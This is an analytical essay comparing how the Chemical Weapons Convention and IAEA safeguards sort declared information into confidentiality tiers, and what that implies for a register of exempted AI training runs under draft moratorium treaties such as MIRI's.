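# Confidentiality tiers in chemical and nuclear arms control as models for a register of exempted AI training runs

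## What an AI exemption register would hold and why some of it would be secret

Arms control treaties require governments to disclose information about their weapons, factories and laboratories, and also limit who may read it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does both, as do the safeguards that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Over several decades, the two systems have had to settle which facts go to the public, which go to other governments, which stay with the inspectors and which never leave the inspected site. An agreement to halt the largest AI training runs would face the same questions as soon as it allowed an exception, because someone would have to record who had permission to train what, and on what evidence.

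### Moratorium, exemption, register

A training run produces an AI model. Specialised chips, often thousands of them, adjust the model's internal numbers for weeks or months until its answers improve. Engineers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps it takes. A moratorium, in this context, is an agreed ban on runs above a set size. An exemption permits a named run, or a class of runs, that the moratorium would otherwise forbid. The exemption register is the official record of the exemptions granted and of the information that applicants submitted to obtain them. Most of the confidentiality problems come from the submitted information, which might include a company's source code.

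Governments grant exemptions because they rarely want to give up a whole technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe how states can gain by curbing a costly military competition but do not want to limit valuable civilian uses of the same technology. A ban on all large AI training runs would stop medical models as well as dangerous ones.

As of early October 2026, there was no publicly known official exemption register, nor any publicly known treaty in force that sets a moratorium on AI training. The chemical and nuclear rules have been applied in practice, but the AI side of the comparison rests only on drafts, proposals and inferences from them.

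Four tiers cover most of that practice, though neither organisation uses these names for them. Anyone may read the public tier. The party tier is open only to the governments bound by the treaty (its States Parties), or to a defined group of them. The secretariat tier is open only to authorised members of the secretariat (the treaty organisation's permanent staff, including inspectors), who do not pass the information to other governments. Inspectors may examine information in the site tier at the facility but may not take it away. Much of the information in these tiers comes from declarations, which governments must submit about their own activities. One declaration may span several tiers. For example, the public might learn that a plant exists, while only the secretariat holds its output figures and the detailed drawings stay in the plant manager's safe.

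### Article IV of the MIRI draft

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence (AI that far outstrips humans at every cognitive task), have drafted a moratorium agreement, which exists in three forms. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that its writers are not policymakers and that many of its numbers are guesses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is longer, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 condenses it. Nobody is close to signing any of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still write, in the abstract of the version published in conference proceedings in July, that the political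 will for such an agreement does not exist.

All three forms put the rules on training in Article IV and use the same thresholds. *Article IV* on the book's website bans parties from conducting or permitting a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which means further training of an existing model, including any model older than the treaty. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them free to download. The post-training limit is stricter because a treaty cannot stop people from using those models, but it can stop large modifications to them.

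The developer's government must report any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to the treaty's agency before the run begins, even if the developer is a private company. The report includes all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and agency staff get supervised access to the training data. The agency may ask for any further document. It also approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run, and the government reports each change as it happens.

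If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice, and a government that thinks the delay excessive may appeal to the agency's head or to its Executive Council. During the run the agency may call for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and it may also call for the finished model. If monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behaviour, the agency can order a pause. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no report.

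The last category is carve-outs, MIRI's word for exemptions. The Executive Council may, by a two-thirds vote, let the agency authorise specific activities that the Director-General deems safe. The examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out can let a run exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight, which is a full exemption, or it can give runs between the thresholds a presumption of approval, which only spares the applicant some procedure.

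Scher and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²² FLOP would take about a week on 16 H100s, Nvidia chips for AI work that together cost around $500,000 in 2025. On the same chips, 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two years. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3×10²⁴ FLOP. Any developer who wanted to train a model with that much compute, for any purpose, would therefore need an exemption.

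The web draft and the longer version part company over who decides.

| | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | International Superintelligence Agency | Coalition Technical Body |
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | At first the United States and China, acting by consensus |
| Runs to report | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Any run above 10²² FLOP |
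| Approval | 30 days without a response counts as approval | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the facility |
| Carve-outs | Two-thirds vote of the Council | The Technical Body authorises; any Council member may veto |

The 2026 summary follows the right-hand column. Silence is never enough for a run to proceed, and inspectors from the two leading AI powers must be present in each other's data centres before a run can start. The agency also passes information about declared runs to both governments, whereas the web draft would have kept it inside the agency unless the agency found a violation. The same research group has therefore proposed both a secretariat tier and a party tier for the same files, which suggests the question is far from settled even among people who agree on nearly everything else.

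In the web draft, the reporting duty stops at 10²⁴ FLOP, so Article IV does not specify what an applicant for a larger run would have to submit, beyond accepting "oversight". In the longer version, the duty covers every run above 10²² FLOP, including exempted runs. Neither version of the article lists the contents of an exemption application or provides for a register of exemptions. The closest provision is in Article V, under which governments give the agency a register of their large chip clusters, with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and update it every 90 days.

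If the reporting duty is the template, which is an inference, an exemption file would hold the applicant's name, the run's purpose, the estimated FLOP, the training code, a log of who had viewed the data, the list of approved changes, any checkpoints the agency had called for, and the approvers' signatures. It would also need the site, chips and dates so that it could be compared with the chip register. Test results might be added later. MIRI would let the agency share summaries of its tests on new models but would keep the details secret by default, releasing them only where the Director-General thinks it necessary to lower the risk of human extinction.

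An entry in the register would matter because Article II presumes that any unauthorised run over the limits aims at superintelligence, and Article XII accepts that states may, as a last resort, use force against facilities that pursue it. A hospital consortium with a valid exemption would therefore want foreign governments to know about the exemption.

### Proposals without exemptions, and registers without a moratorium

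*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, but it applies the limit to civilian and military systems alike and has no exemption clause among its substantive articles. A future agency could lift the threshold once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Miotti also gives that agency the task of researching highly powerful systems, so it might become the only place where large runs happen, though he does not say this explicitly. A treaty of this kind needs neither an exemption register nor confidentiality rules for one, which is an advantage to weigh against the loss of useful models.

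The two drafts also use slightly different units. Miotti counts single-precision operations, while MIRI's texts take the higher of the half-precision equivalent and the total operations in whatever format the developer used. Any register that compared runs across countries would first have to resolve this difference.

Treaties can also exempt a whole sector, which leaves nothing to record because nobody has to submit a file. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first binding international treaty on AI, but expects its exemption of most private-sector activity to limit its effect. A register becomes necessary when permission applies to a particular training run.

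The national registry proposed in Carnegie Endowment (2023) is a closer parallel on secrecy. Developers of large models would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, and governments would outlaw the deployment of unregistered models. The proposal covers permission to deploy models and does not involve a moratorium. Developers would keep the models and data files themselves, but the registry would still need strong protection against hackers, which implies that the records alone would be worth stealing.

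### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives the most developed explanation of why governments don't publish everything and let others check for themselves, though it concerns weapons rather than AI. It argues that governments hold back because inspectors looking for a forbidden weapon would also see other things. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the scarcity of arms control, is incomplete on this account, because a government that wanted to prove its honesty could otherwise just let inspectors in.

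Their model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that monitors it. In slightly simplified notation, the first will keep its word if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus the deal creates by letting both sides avoid arming or war. W is what the cheater could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it would get under punishment, k is the cost of the effort, and δ is a discount on the future. The left side is the reward the cheater stands to lose, weighted by the chance of exposure, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Better monitoring raises τ, so the deal fails if monitoring falls below a minimum level, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

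The security requirement limits how open the monitored state can be. The more the monitoring state sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some level of openness it gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by honouring the deal. An agreement that depends on inspections is possible only if the minimum openness that the first requirement needs does not exceed the maximum that the second allows. The model implies that if openness revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

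Arms inspections have threatened to expose very different kinds of secrets. In Iraq after the Gulf War, the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, so a thorough inspection of the programmes would have exposed his security arrangements to a government that was trying to overthrow him. Britain between the world wars resisted inspections because they would have revealed how small its military stocks had become. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then decided it could not accept the same inspections at home. The eventual treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower methods, including a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

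Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But senior American officials took its obstruction as evidence that it was still hiding weapons work. A government that withheld parts of an exemption file for purely commercial reasons could expect the same suspicion.

The trade-off explains why a government might object to a disclosure rule while fully intending to obey the treaty. But it is not the only influence on what governments accept. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead adversaries to accept agreements they would have refused in calmer times, sometimes with intensive verification.

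### One training run, three readers

Coe and Vaynman do not discuss AI, so applying their argument to a training run is an inference. Suppose a government obtains an exemption to train a medical model with 3×10²⁴ FLOP. The register would record that 1,000 H100 chips at a named data centre will train it from 1 March to 29 May.

A rival government can use the number of chips and the number of days to calculate the most computation the project could perform. At their full rated speed in half-precision arithmetic, 1,000 such chips can perform about 7.7×10²⁴ operations in 90 days. That is too few for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a level that GPT-4 was the first model to pass, according to the estimate that MIRI cites. If inspectors confirm the number of chips, the rival can be fairly confident that the medical project is not cover for something much larger.

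A competing company can divide the declared 3×10²⁴ operations by the number the chips could have performed. The result, about 39%, shows how efficiently the developer's engineers use their hardware. The competitor can also estimate what the project cost, though the entry states neither figure. A thief would know the address where the finished model will be held from 30 May, and the model is small enough to copy and worth as much as the run cost.

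Removing the dates from the register would keep a thief from learning when a run takes place, but it would also keep a rival from working out the upper limit on the run's computation. Training code is harder to handle, because the lines that prove to an inspector that the run is what the applicant claims are often the same lines a competitor would pay for. In the missile factory, the secrets that could be kept were at least separate from the objects that were banned. The risk may also fall on a different party. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the state that opens itself to monitoring bears the risk, whereas here a government would make the declaration and a company might suffer the loss.

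Coe and Vaynman do see a partial solution, in which a third party receives the sensitive information and tells the other side only whether the declaring state has complied. For the medical model, an agency would read the whole file and tell the rival only whether the run stayed within its exemption. Both sides would have to believe that the agency was impartial and that nobody had infiltrated it. The UN inspectors sent to Iraq in the 1990s were supposed to be such a third party, but the CIA reportedly infiltrated their teams.

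## How the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts declared information

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, is a third party of the kind that Coe and Vaynman describe. Besides telling governments whether the others have complied with the convention, it collects declarations from each State Party and passes much of what they contain to all the rest. Its confidentiality rules therefore have to protect documents that more than 190 governments may be entitled to read.

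The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) sets out the principles, and the *Policy on Confidentiality* (OPCW, 2017) explains them in detail. The Conference of the States Parties, the assembly of all member governments, adopted the policy at its first session in 1997 and last revised it in November 2017. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page lists no later version.

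Suppose a chemical plant makes several hundred tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but is also a precursor of mustard gas. Making it for ink is legal, but the government must declare the plant every year under Article VI, which covers the chemical activities that the Convention permits. The declaration gives the plant's name and address, what it makes and how much.

### From the plant to The Hague

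The company sends its figures to the national authority, the office through which each government deals with the OPCW. Only an official representative of the State Party may give information to the OPCW, and the State Party decides how confidential that information is. In *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greco (1991) noted that the draft treaty's confidentiality rules did not mention the companies whose plants inspectors would visit, and suggested that governments take the companies' advice where necessary. The confidentiality policy now counts damage to a commercial firm among the grounds for secrecy, but it gives the firm no part in choosing the classification.

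If an exemption register copied this arrangement, an AI developer would be in the chemical company's position. It would own the training code, but its government would decide how to label it.

OPCW (2008), a supplement to the handbook that governments use to prepare their declarations, describes how they delivered classified papers at that time. A diplomat made an appointment with the Secretariat's Declarations Branch, took the papers to the headquarters and handed them over in front of two staff members, who checked the diplomat's OPCW identity card. A signed consignment note recorded the transfer. The Secretariat asked governments not to send classified papers by e-mail, post, courier or ordinary fax, because it could not guarantee that nobody had read them on the way. The 2017 policy permits more electronic transmission, under procedures set by the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat.

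Once the declaration arrives, the Secretariat registers its source and checks whether it contains confidential information. If something looks confidential but has no label, the Director-General or a delegate gives it a provisional one and promptly asks the government to confirm, change or remove it. As far as effective verification allows, the Secretariat then files information about the plant under a code, so that a page seen on its own would not directly identify the site.

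### What goes to governments and what goes to the public

Under paragraph 2 of the annex, information is confidential if the State Party that supplied it, and to which it refers, designates it as confidential. It is also confidential if the Director-General judges that its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage that State Party or the mechanisms for implementing the Convention.

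The same paragraph limits what a government can achieve by calling its information confidential. Each State Party needs certain data to be sure that the others are still complying, and the Secretariat must provide these data routinely. They include three kinds of material:

- the initial and annual reports and declarations that governments submit under Articles III to VI;
- general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification;
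- any other information that the Convention promises to all States Parties.

Articles III to V deal with chemical weapons and the facilities that produced them. Article VI deals with civilian industry, so the list includes the declaration from the thiodiglycol plant. A separate annex on verification sets out how the information is sent, and governments receive some of it only on request. The Secretariat can provide it without further internal approval.

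In 2008, when a confidential document was ready, the Secretariat sent the country's permanent representative a fax saying that "a document" had arrived. The fax omitted the title if the title was itself confidential. The representative or an alternate then collected the document in person. Any other official needed a letter of authorisation sent in advance.

The OPCW annex forbids publishing anything the organisation obtains while implementing the Convention, with three exceptions. The organisation may compile and release general information on implementation, in line with decisions of the Conference or the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body. It may release any information if the State Party it refers to expressly consents. It may also release classified information through special procedures, which the Conference must approve and which must ensure that every release strictly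 conforms to the needs of the Convention.

OPCW (2025), the organisation's report on implementation during 2024, is an example of the general information that anyone may read. It opens with a chapter on verification. Any data from the thiodiglycol plant would appear in such a report only as part of a total.

### Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected

If the government considers the plant's declaration confidential, it has to choose one of three classes. Under the policy, the choice should depend on how much damage disclosure could do and how much of a particular advantage it could give to some other state, company or person.

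| Class | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Examples, besides declarations |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Would be prejudicial to the Convention's effectiveness or credibility, or to the interests of a State Party, firm or citizen | General reports on verification; routine confidential correspondence; less sensitive working papers |
| OPCW Protected | May cause substantial damage to the same interests | Unpublished information about production processes; general cost data; inspection plans and reports; agreements on how to inspect a particular facility |
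| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage to them, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis; process flow diagrams; site plans; lists of customers and the quantities each one bought |

The three tiers do not use a consistent test of harm. The middle tier requires only that disclosure "may" cause substantial damage, while the tiers above and below it require that disclosure "would" cause harm. The policy does not define how much worse serious damage is than substantial damage, and it provides no monetary or other measure of either.

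The policy lists declarations among its examples for all three classes, but the examples are only illustrations, and the originating State Party has primary authority over the classification. Two governments can therefore follow the rules and still classify almost identical declarations differently. A government whose chemical industry already publishes its output might mark its thiodiglycol declaration Restricted, while a neighbour with a single producer and an anxious export customer might mark its own Highly Protected.

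A document's label affects how carefully people must handle it. Before anyone in the Secretariat copies a Highly Protected paper, a senior colleague must normally give registered consent. The Secretariat numbers each copy, records how many it makes, and keeps track of who has the information. A document as a whole takes the label of the most sensitive information in it. To keep one confidential figure from restricting the rest of the document, the author may label paragraphs separately or move the confidential material into an annex.

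### Why a label does not choose the readers

The classes in the OPCW policy indicate how sensitive information is, not who may see it. In national secrecy systems, by contrast, a higher class usually means fewer readers. Part V, paragraph 1.4, separates a document's class from its dissemination, which depends on factors such as the subject and the recipient's intended use and need to know. A high class does not prevent dissemination that the Convention requires, a rule the policy repeats under each of the three class headings, including Highly Protected.

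So if the government puts the top label on its thiodiglycol declaration, other governments still receive everything in it that the Convention entitles them to see. Because of the label, the Secretariat records the number of copies and who received each one, and the receiving governments have to protect the information at least as well as they protect comparable secrets of their own.

Under the need-to-know rule, access depends on a person's task and not on rank. This usually keeps the number of readers small, as it does inside the Secretariat. But the policy treats every State Party as having an unconditional need to know whatever assures it that the others are complying. Without that provision, a State Party's access to a rival's declarations could depend on an official's opinion of what it needed.

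A leak can start in any capital that receives the document. A State Party must explain on request how it handles information from the OPCW, and under the policy its explanation must include the names of the people who received confidential information. The treaty's annex requires only "details on the handling", so the policy is more demanding. Even so, the reply need only confirm that the government's standards are high enough. A government deciding what to declare has to consider the standards of the least careful recipient as well as those of the OPCW.

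Under Part V, paragraph 1.5, even unclassified information is protected from release until the OPCW clears it through a separate procedure. The OPCW supplement told governments in 2008 that the Secretariat strictly controlled unclassified material from member states and would not make any of it public without the consent of the state concerned. A journalist could not obtain a declaration from the thiodiglycol plant whether it was unclassified or Highly Protected, though an unclassified one would be easier to copy and store.

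### The 1991 categories

The negotiators at one point planned to sort information by who could read it. In 1989 France proposed gathering the scattered confidentiality provisions into one annex, and the other negotiators agreed. By 1991, according to Greco, an appendix to the draft treaty contained a classification system with four categories: information for public use, for States Parties, for the Technical Secretariat, and information that inspectors could not take from the plant.

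Greco wanted the classification system in the annex, as an additional guarantee for governments. The final text requires only that a system exist. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW made arrangements before the Convention entered into force. An expert group of the Commission compiled a policy from parts it had already agreed in separate papers. The Commission adopted the draft in July 1995, and the Conference adopted it two years later with the three sensitivity classes.

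Under the 1991 scheme, whoever chose a document's category also chose its readers. A State Party with the right to label its own information could have marked an awkward declaration "Technical Secretariat" and kept it from its rivals. The change to sensitivity classes means that a State Party can control the label while the treaty sets who may read the document.

The public, party, secretariat and site tiers are much closer to the 1991 categories than to the three classes now in force. They are still a reasonable interpretation of how the OPCW works, but readers have to piece them together from its rules on access and release.

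| Tier | Rules that produce it |
|---|---|
| Public | General information cleared for publication, and information that a State Party agrees to release |
| Party | Declarations, general verification reports and whatever else the Convention promises to all States Parties |
| Secretariat | Other confidential information, which staff may use if their work requires it but may not pass to any government on their own authority |
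| Site | Sensitive documents that stay under lock and key at the plant, for inspectors to use during a visit |

No class corresponds to any one of these rows. A Protected document may be a declaration sent to every government or a plan for a future inspection, which would be of little use if the plant's own government could read it.

The boundary between the party and secretariat tiers is also less firm than it looks in a table, because a file can stay in the secretariat tier for years and then go to a single foreign government. If inspectors visit the thiodiglycol plant, their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. If the report has to go beyond the Secretariat and the inspected government, the Secretariat first makes the information less sensitive if necessary. Another government may have a specific reason to see more, for example because it has asked under Article IX for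 clarification of a suspicious activity. The Director-General, or one senior official with delegated authority, can then approve access if the state that supplied the information, or the state it refers to, agrees.

### Who can change a label

Originator control is the rule that whoever supplied information decides its classification and must consent to lowering it. In the OPCW the originator is the State Party. If the government that declared the thiodiglycol plant asks for a different classification, the Secretariat makes the change, although the Director-General may first discuss the consequences. Other States Parties that have received the document, and Secretariat officials from branch head upwards who use it, may also ask for a change, but they need a clear operational reason and the originating government's written consent.

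A government's control over the classification of its information extends to documents it did not write. Suppose a Secretariat analyst surveys thiodiglycol production in twelve countries, one of which marked its declaration Highly Protected. The survey must normally carry at least that label, even if the other eleven governments chose Restricted. The Secretariat cannot lower the classification of the one country's figure in the survey without that country's written consent. A compilation may also need a higher label than any of its sources if the combined information reveals more than the separate declarations did.

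When the Secretariat generates information, the author proposes a classification and the Director-General or a delegate makes the final decision. But if a Secretariat document refers to a State Party in a way that influenced the document's classification, the Director-General needs that state's express written consent to declassify it.

A classification lasts indefinitely unless the government that supplied the information sets an end date. The Director-General may write to governments from time to time, usually when clearing out old records, to ask them to agree to declassification. If a government does not reply, its information stays classified, because nothing in the policy treats silence as consent. A declaration from 1998 can therefore remain Highly Protected long after the plant has closed.

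A successful request for declassification removes a document's classification but does not make it public. The document joins the other unclassified material that the OPCW may not release without a further decision.

### Release beyond the member governments

The policy distinguishes dissemination from release. Dissemination is authorised sharing within the OPCW and with the governments of its States Parties. Release is authorised disclosure to anyone else, including the public, another international organisation or a government that has not joined the Convention. Disclosure to a ministry in a member state also counts as release if the ministry's work has nothing to do with the Convention. The routine transfer of the thiodiglycol declaration to other States Parties is therefore dissemination, however many of them receive it.

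The Director-General may publish three kinds of non-confidential information without asking the Council or Conference:

- general information on implementation that contains nothing relating specifically to any State Party;
- factual information about the organisation, other than on its security and personnel;
- unclassified information about a State Party, if that state has asked for or consented to its publication.

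The Conference approves a list of what may be released under the first of these headings. According to the policy, the list could include blank declaration forms, model documents, summaries of the verification programme and descriptions of inspection methods. Anyone could then find out what kinds of information the thiodiglycol plant has to report, but not the information itself. Requests for anything beyond the list must go to the Council or the Conference.

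Publishing totals protects individual plants only if enough of them contribute to each total. A worldwide figure for thiodiglycol production would not appear to relate to any particular State Party, but if only one country made the chemical, the figure would reveal that country's production. An AI exemption register might have this problem more severely, because a moratorium would probably allow only a few very large runs. If the register published the total computation for a year with two exemptions, and one of the two developers had already announced its own figure, a reader could subtract that figure from the total to find the other developer's. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the OPCW policy was not written for such small numbers.

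Releasing confidential information takes more steps. The Director-General drafts a proposal that explains the need for release, considers the original grounds for secrecy and, where possible, puts the information into a less sensitive form. If the information came from a State Party or refers to one, the Director-General must obtain that state's written consent. The Council or Conference then decides whether the recipient has a clear need to know and whether the release conforms with the needs of the Convention. This decision is unnecessary if the State Party to which the information refers has requested or agreed to the release.

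Most of the cases that the policy foresees involve much more limited disclosure than publication. For example, the Council might take a matter to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly, or the organisation might request an opinion from the International Court of Justice. Classified information may go only to a recipient that the Director-General believes can protect it, under an agreement on how to handle it. The proposal can add further conditions, such as requiring the recipient to return or destroy the papers after a set period, or to view them only on a screen during a meeting.

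The treaty and the policy treat consent somewhat differently. The annex lists consent and the special procedure for classified information as separate grounds for release, which suggests that the procedure could work without consent. The policy makes written consent part of the procedure, but says a government must not withhold it to avoid its obligations under the Convention. It does not say who decides whether a government has done so. The Council or Conference could arguably go ahead despite a bad-faith refusal, because the policy gives them the decision whenever the state has not agreed. A government accused of cheating would presumably argue that there is no valid proposal to vote on without its signature.

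### Whether governments can over-classify

These rules allow a government to mark every page it sends as Highly Protected and to leave the label in place for ever. When the Director-General decides whether information is confidential, he or she must weigh the damage disclosure could cause and the advantage it could give others against the needs of verification and the benefits of telling the public how the Convention is working. A State Party "could" consider the same factors but does not have to. The annex requires criteria that everyone applies uniformly, but it also requires the system to protect the rights of the states that provide the information, and on labels the policy strongly favours those states.

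Part III, paragraph 4.4 of the policy sets a general limit on confidentiality. Calling information confidential must not undermine a State Party's duty to demonstrate compliance or keep other governments from receiving information that the Convention requires to be shared with them. A State Party also must not use confidentiality to conceal non-compliance.

How much these limits achieve depends on whom the information is being hidden from. Suppose the thiodiglycol plant declares 400 tonnes, makes 600, and diverts the difference to a weapons programme, and its government marks the declaration Highly Protected. The false figure gets the same protection as a true one, because the policy's definition of information includes information that is wrong. But over-classification would gain the government very little in this case, because the Secretariat can still see the figure and inspectors can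 still compare it with the plant's records. If the inspectors find a discrepancy and still consider it relevant to compliance after full consultation, the government cannot object to its inclusion in their preliminary findings. Other States Parties also keep their access to whatever the Convention promises them.

The ban on blocking dissemination seems to matter more than the ban on concealment. To apply the ban on concealment, someone has to suspect a violation and show that the secrecy serves to hide it. Under the ban on blocking dissemination, the Secretariat can pass on a declaration without judging why the government chose a high label. This would also be useful in an exemption register, where other governments could easily mistake commercial secrecy for cheating.

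The rule gives the public much less. Researchers and newspapers gain no right to any document, and researchers cannot ask for a lower classification. A government with nothing to conceal can also over-classify out of caution or habit, and most of the extra work falls on others. Secretariat staff must follow stricter copying and record-keeping procedures, documents that use the information take on its high classification, and foreign ministries have more papers to lock away. Greco warned in 1991, with the experience of nuclear safeguards in mind, that overly strict confidentiality could hamper the transparency on which confidence in an arms control treaty depends.

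The Director-General's annual report on confidentiality could help to show whether this is happening. Part X of the OPCW policy requires the report to estimate how many confidential items the Secretariat received, generated, stored and disseminated during the year. The report must also describe the items released to outsiders and any losses or breaches. But the policy does not require a count by class or by originating government. If the number of confidential items doubled, the required figures would not show whether governments had submitted more sensitive information or had begun to classify information more readily. A count of Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected items across all States Parties would not reveal any plant's secrets, and repeating it over several years would show any drift towards the highest class.

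## How the IAEA limits who sees safeguards information

Suppose a country has a single factory that makes uranium fuel for power reactors. Its government reports to the IAEA how much uranium arrives, how much leaves as finished fuel and how much the factory loses as waste. The IAEA keeps these figures to itself, and other governments normally receive only its conclusion on whether the country's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. Under the OPCW's practice, every other member government could read the figures. The IAEA is therefore a better match than the OPCW for the third party in Coe and Vaynman's model.

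### The rule in paragraph 5

Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Their agreements with the IAEA follow a model from the early 1970s known as INFCIRC/153, after its number in the agency's series of information circulars. Paragraph 5 of the model obliges the agency to do everything it can to keep business secrets, and anything else it learns in confidence, from getting out. It also forbids the agency to publish anything it obtains in carrying out the agreement, or to pass it to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions:

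- The agency may give specific information about a state to its Board of Governors, a body of 35 governments, and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only as far as the agency's responsibilities require.
- The Board may decide to publish summarised information on the nuclear material under safeguards, if the states directly concerned agree.

Older rules, which applied mainly to particular projects and supplies, were slightly more open. The 1968 text, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), let the Board publish summarised lists of safeguarded items on its own authority and required consent only for anything further, whereas INFCIRC/153 requires consent even for the summaries.

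The chemical annex lists what the OPCW must send to every State Party, whereas paragraph 5 lists what the IAEA may pass on, and no government can use it to demand another country's figures. The ban on disclosure covers everything the agency obtains through safeguards, so the fuel factory's government does not have to mark its report confidential to keep it from other governments.

Paragraph 5 binds the agency but not the inspected state, so a government remains free to announce what the IAEA has concluded about it. For example, in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, Shimizu (2026) noted with satisfaction that the agency had again drawn its "broader conclusion" for Japan, as it had every year since 2004. This is the most favourable finding available, and it means that all the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

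### From a factory's report to a public statement

INFCIRC/153 requires the government to report changes in the factory's uranium stock within 30 days after the end of the month in which they occur. Inspectors check the report against the factory's books and the uranium itself. The agency also compares what the factory received with what the supplier reported sending. The figures stay in the secretariat tier throughout.

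The secretariat then evaluates the country as a whole. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), the divisions that ran inspections wrote an evaluation of each state, a committee made up mostly of division directors reviewed it, and the results fed into an annual report. Besides declarations, the evaluations drew on environmental samples, which inspectors had begun to take and which can show whether a plant has enriched uranium further than it declared. By the end of June 1997, inspectors had collected baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material) in 26 states. The agency kept the samples anonymous during analysis so that laboratories would not learn where they came from.

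Paragraph 90 of INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to inform the government that owns the uranium of the results of inspections and the conclusions for each material balance area, a zone in which operators measure the material that goes in and out. But according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), the secretariat explained in 1997 that it did not report detailed inspection results unless it had found a discrepancy or some other problem.

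The Additional Protocol is a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access to look for undeclared nuclear activities. The agency's Board approved the model text in May 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 prompted a review of the safeguards system. Under Article 10, the agency must tell a state what it has done there within 60 days. If it has raised a question with the state, it must report the results within 30 days of establishing them. It also reports its conclusions every year. During the negotiations, Argentina asked for the analysis behind those conclusions, but Article 10 does not require the agency to provide it. A government may therefore learn that it has passed without learning how the secretariat reached that view.

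Other governments read the Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR), which the Director General submits to the Board each year and which sorts countries into groups. In the report for 2007, as Rosenthal and colleagues summarise it, 82 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 47 of them, the secretariat had found no sign of diverted declared material or of undeclared material or activities, so it drew the broader conclusion. For the other 35, it was still evaluating whether anything was undeclared, and concluded only that the declared material remained in peaceful use. The secretariat would use a year of accounts from the fuel factory to help place one country in one of these two groups.

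The public receives the Safeguards Statement, which gives the overall conclusions, and some background. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* (Nuclear Engineering International) reported that the figures published for 2024 included more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The Statement is first a Board paper, and a decision is needed to release it. The text of Australia's June 2026 speech to the Board ended with a request to make the Statement for 2025 and its background public (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*, 2026).

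| Document | What it would reveal about the fuel factory | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material report | Quantities and dates | Secretariat staff who need it |
| State evaluation | The secretariat's analysis of the factory and the rest of the country | Secretariat staff who need it |
| Report to the inspected state | Conclusions, with details of any discrepancy | That state |
| Safeguards Implementation Report | Normally only its share of grouped figures | The Board and other IAEA member governments |
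| Special report on one state | Whatever the Board needs to judge a problem | The Board, other member governments and sometimes the UN Security Council |
| Safeguards Statement | The conclusion for a whole group of countries | Anyone, after release |

### Governments outside the Board

Paragraph 5 mentions only the Board, but many others receive the Board's papers. *IAEA Archives and release of records of Board of Governors* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2016) explains that restricted documents go to all IAEA member states, the United Nations and some of its agencies, and organisations such as the European Union and the League of Arab States. Online access through the IAEA's *GovAtom* service is similarly open to Board members, staff in every member state's permanent mission and officials of its competent authorities, provided that the mission signs and stamps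 the registration form.

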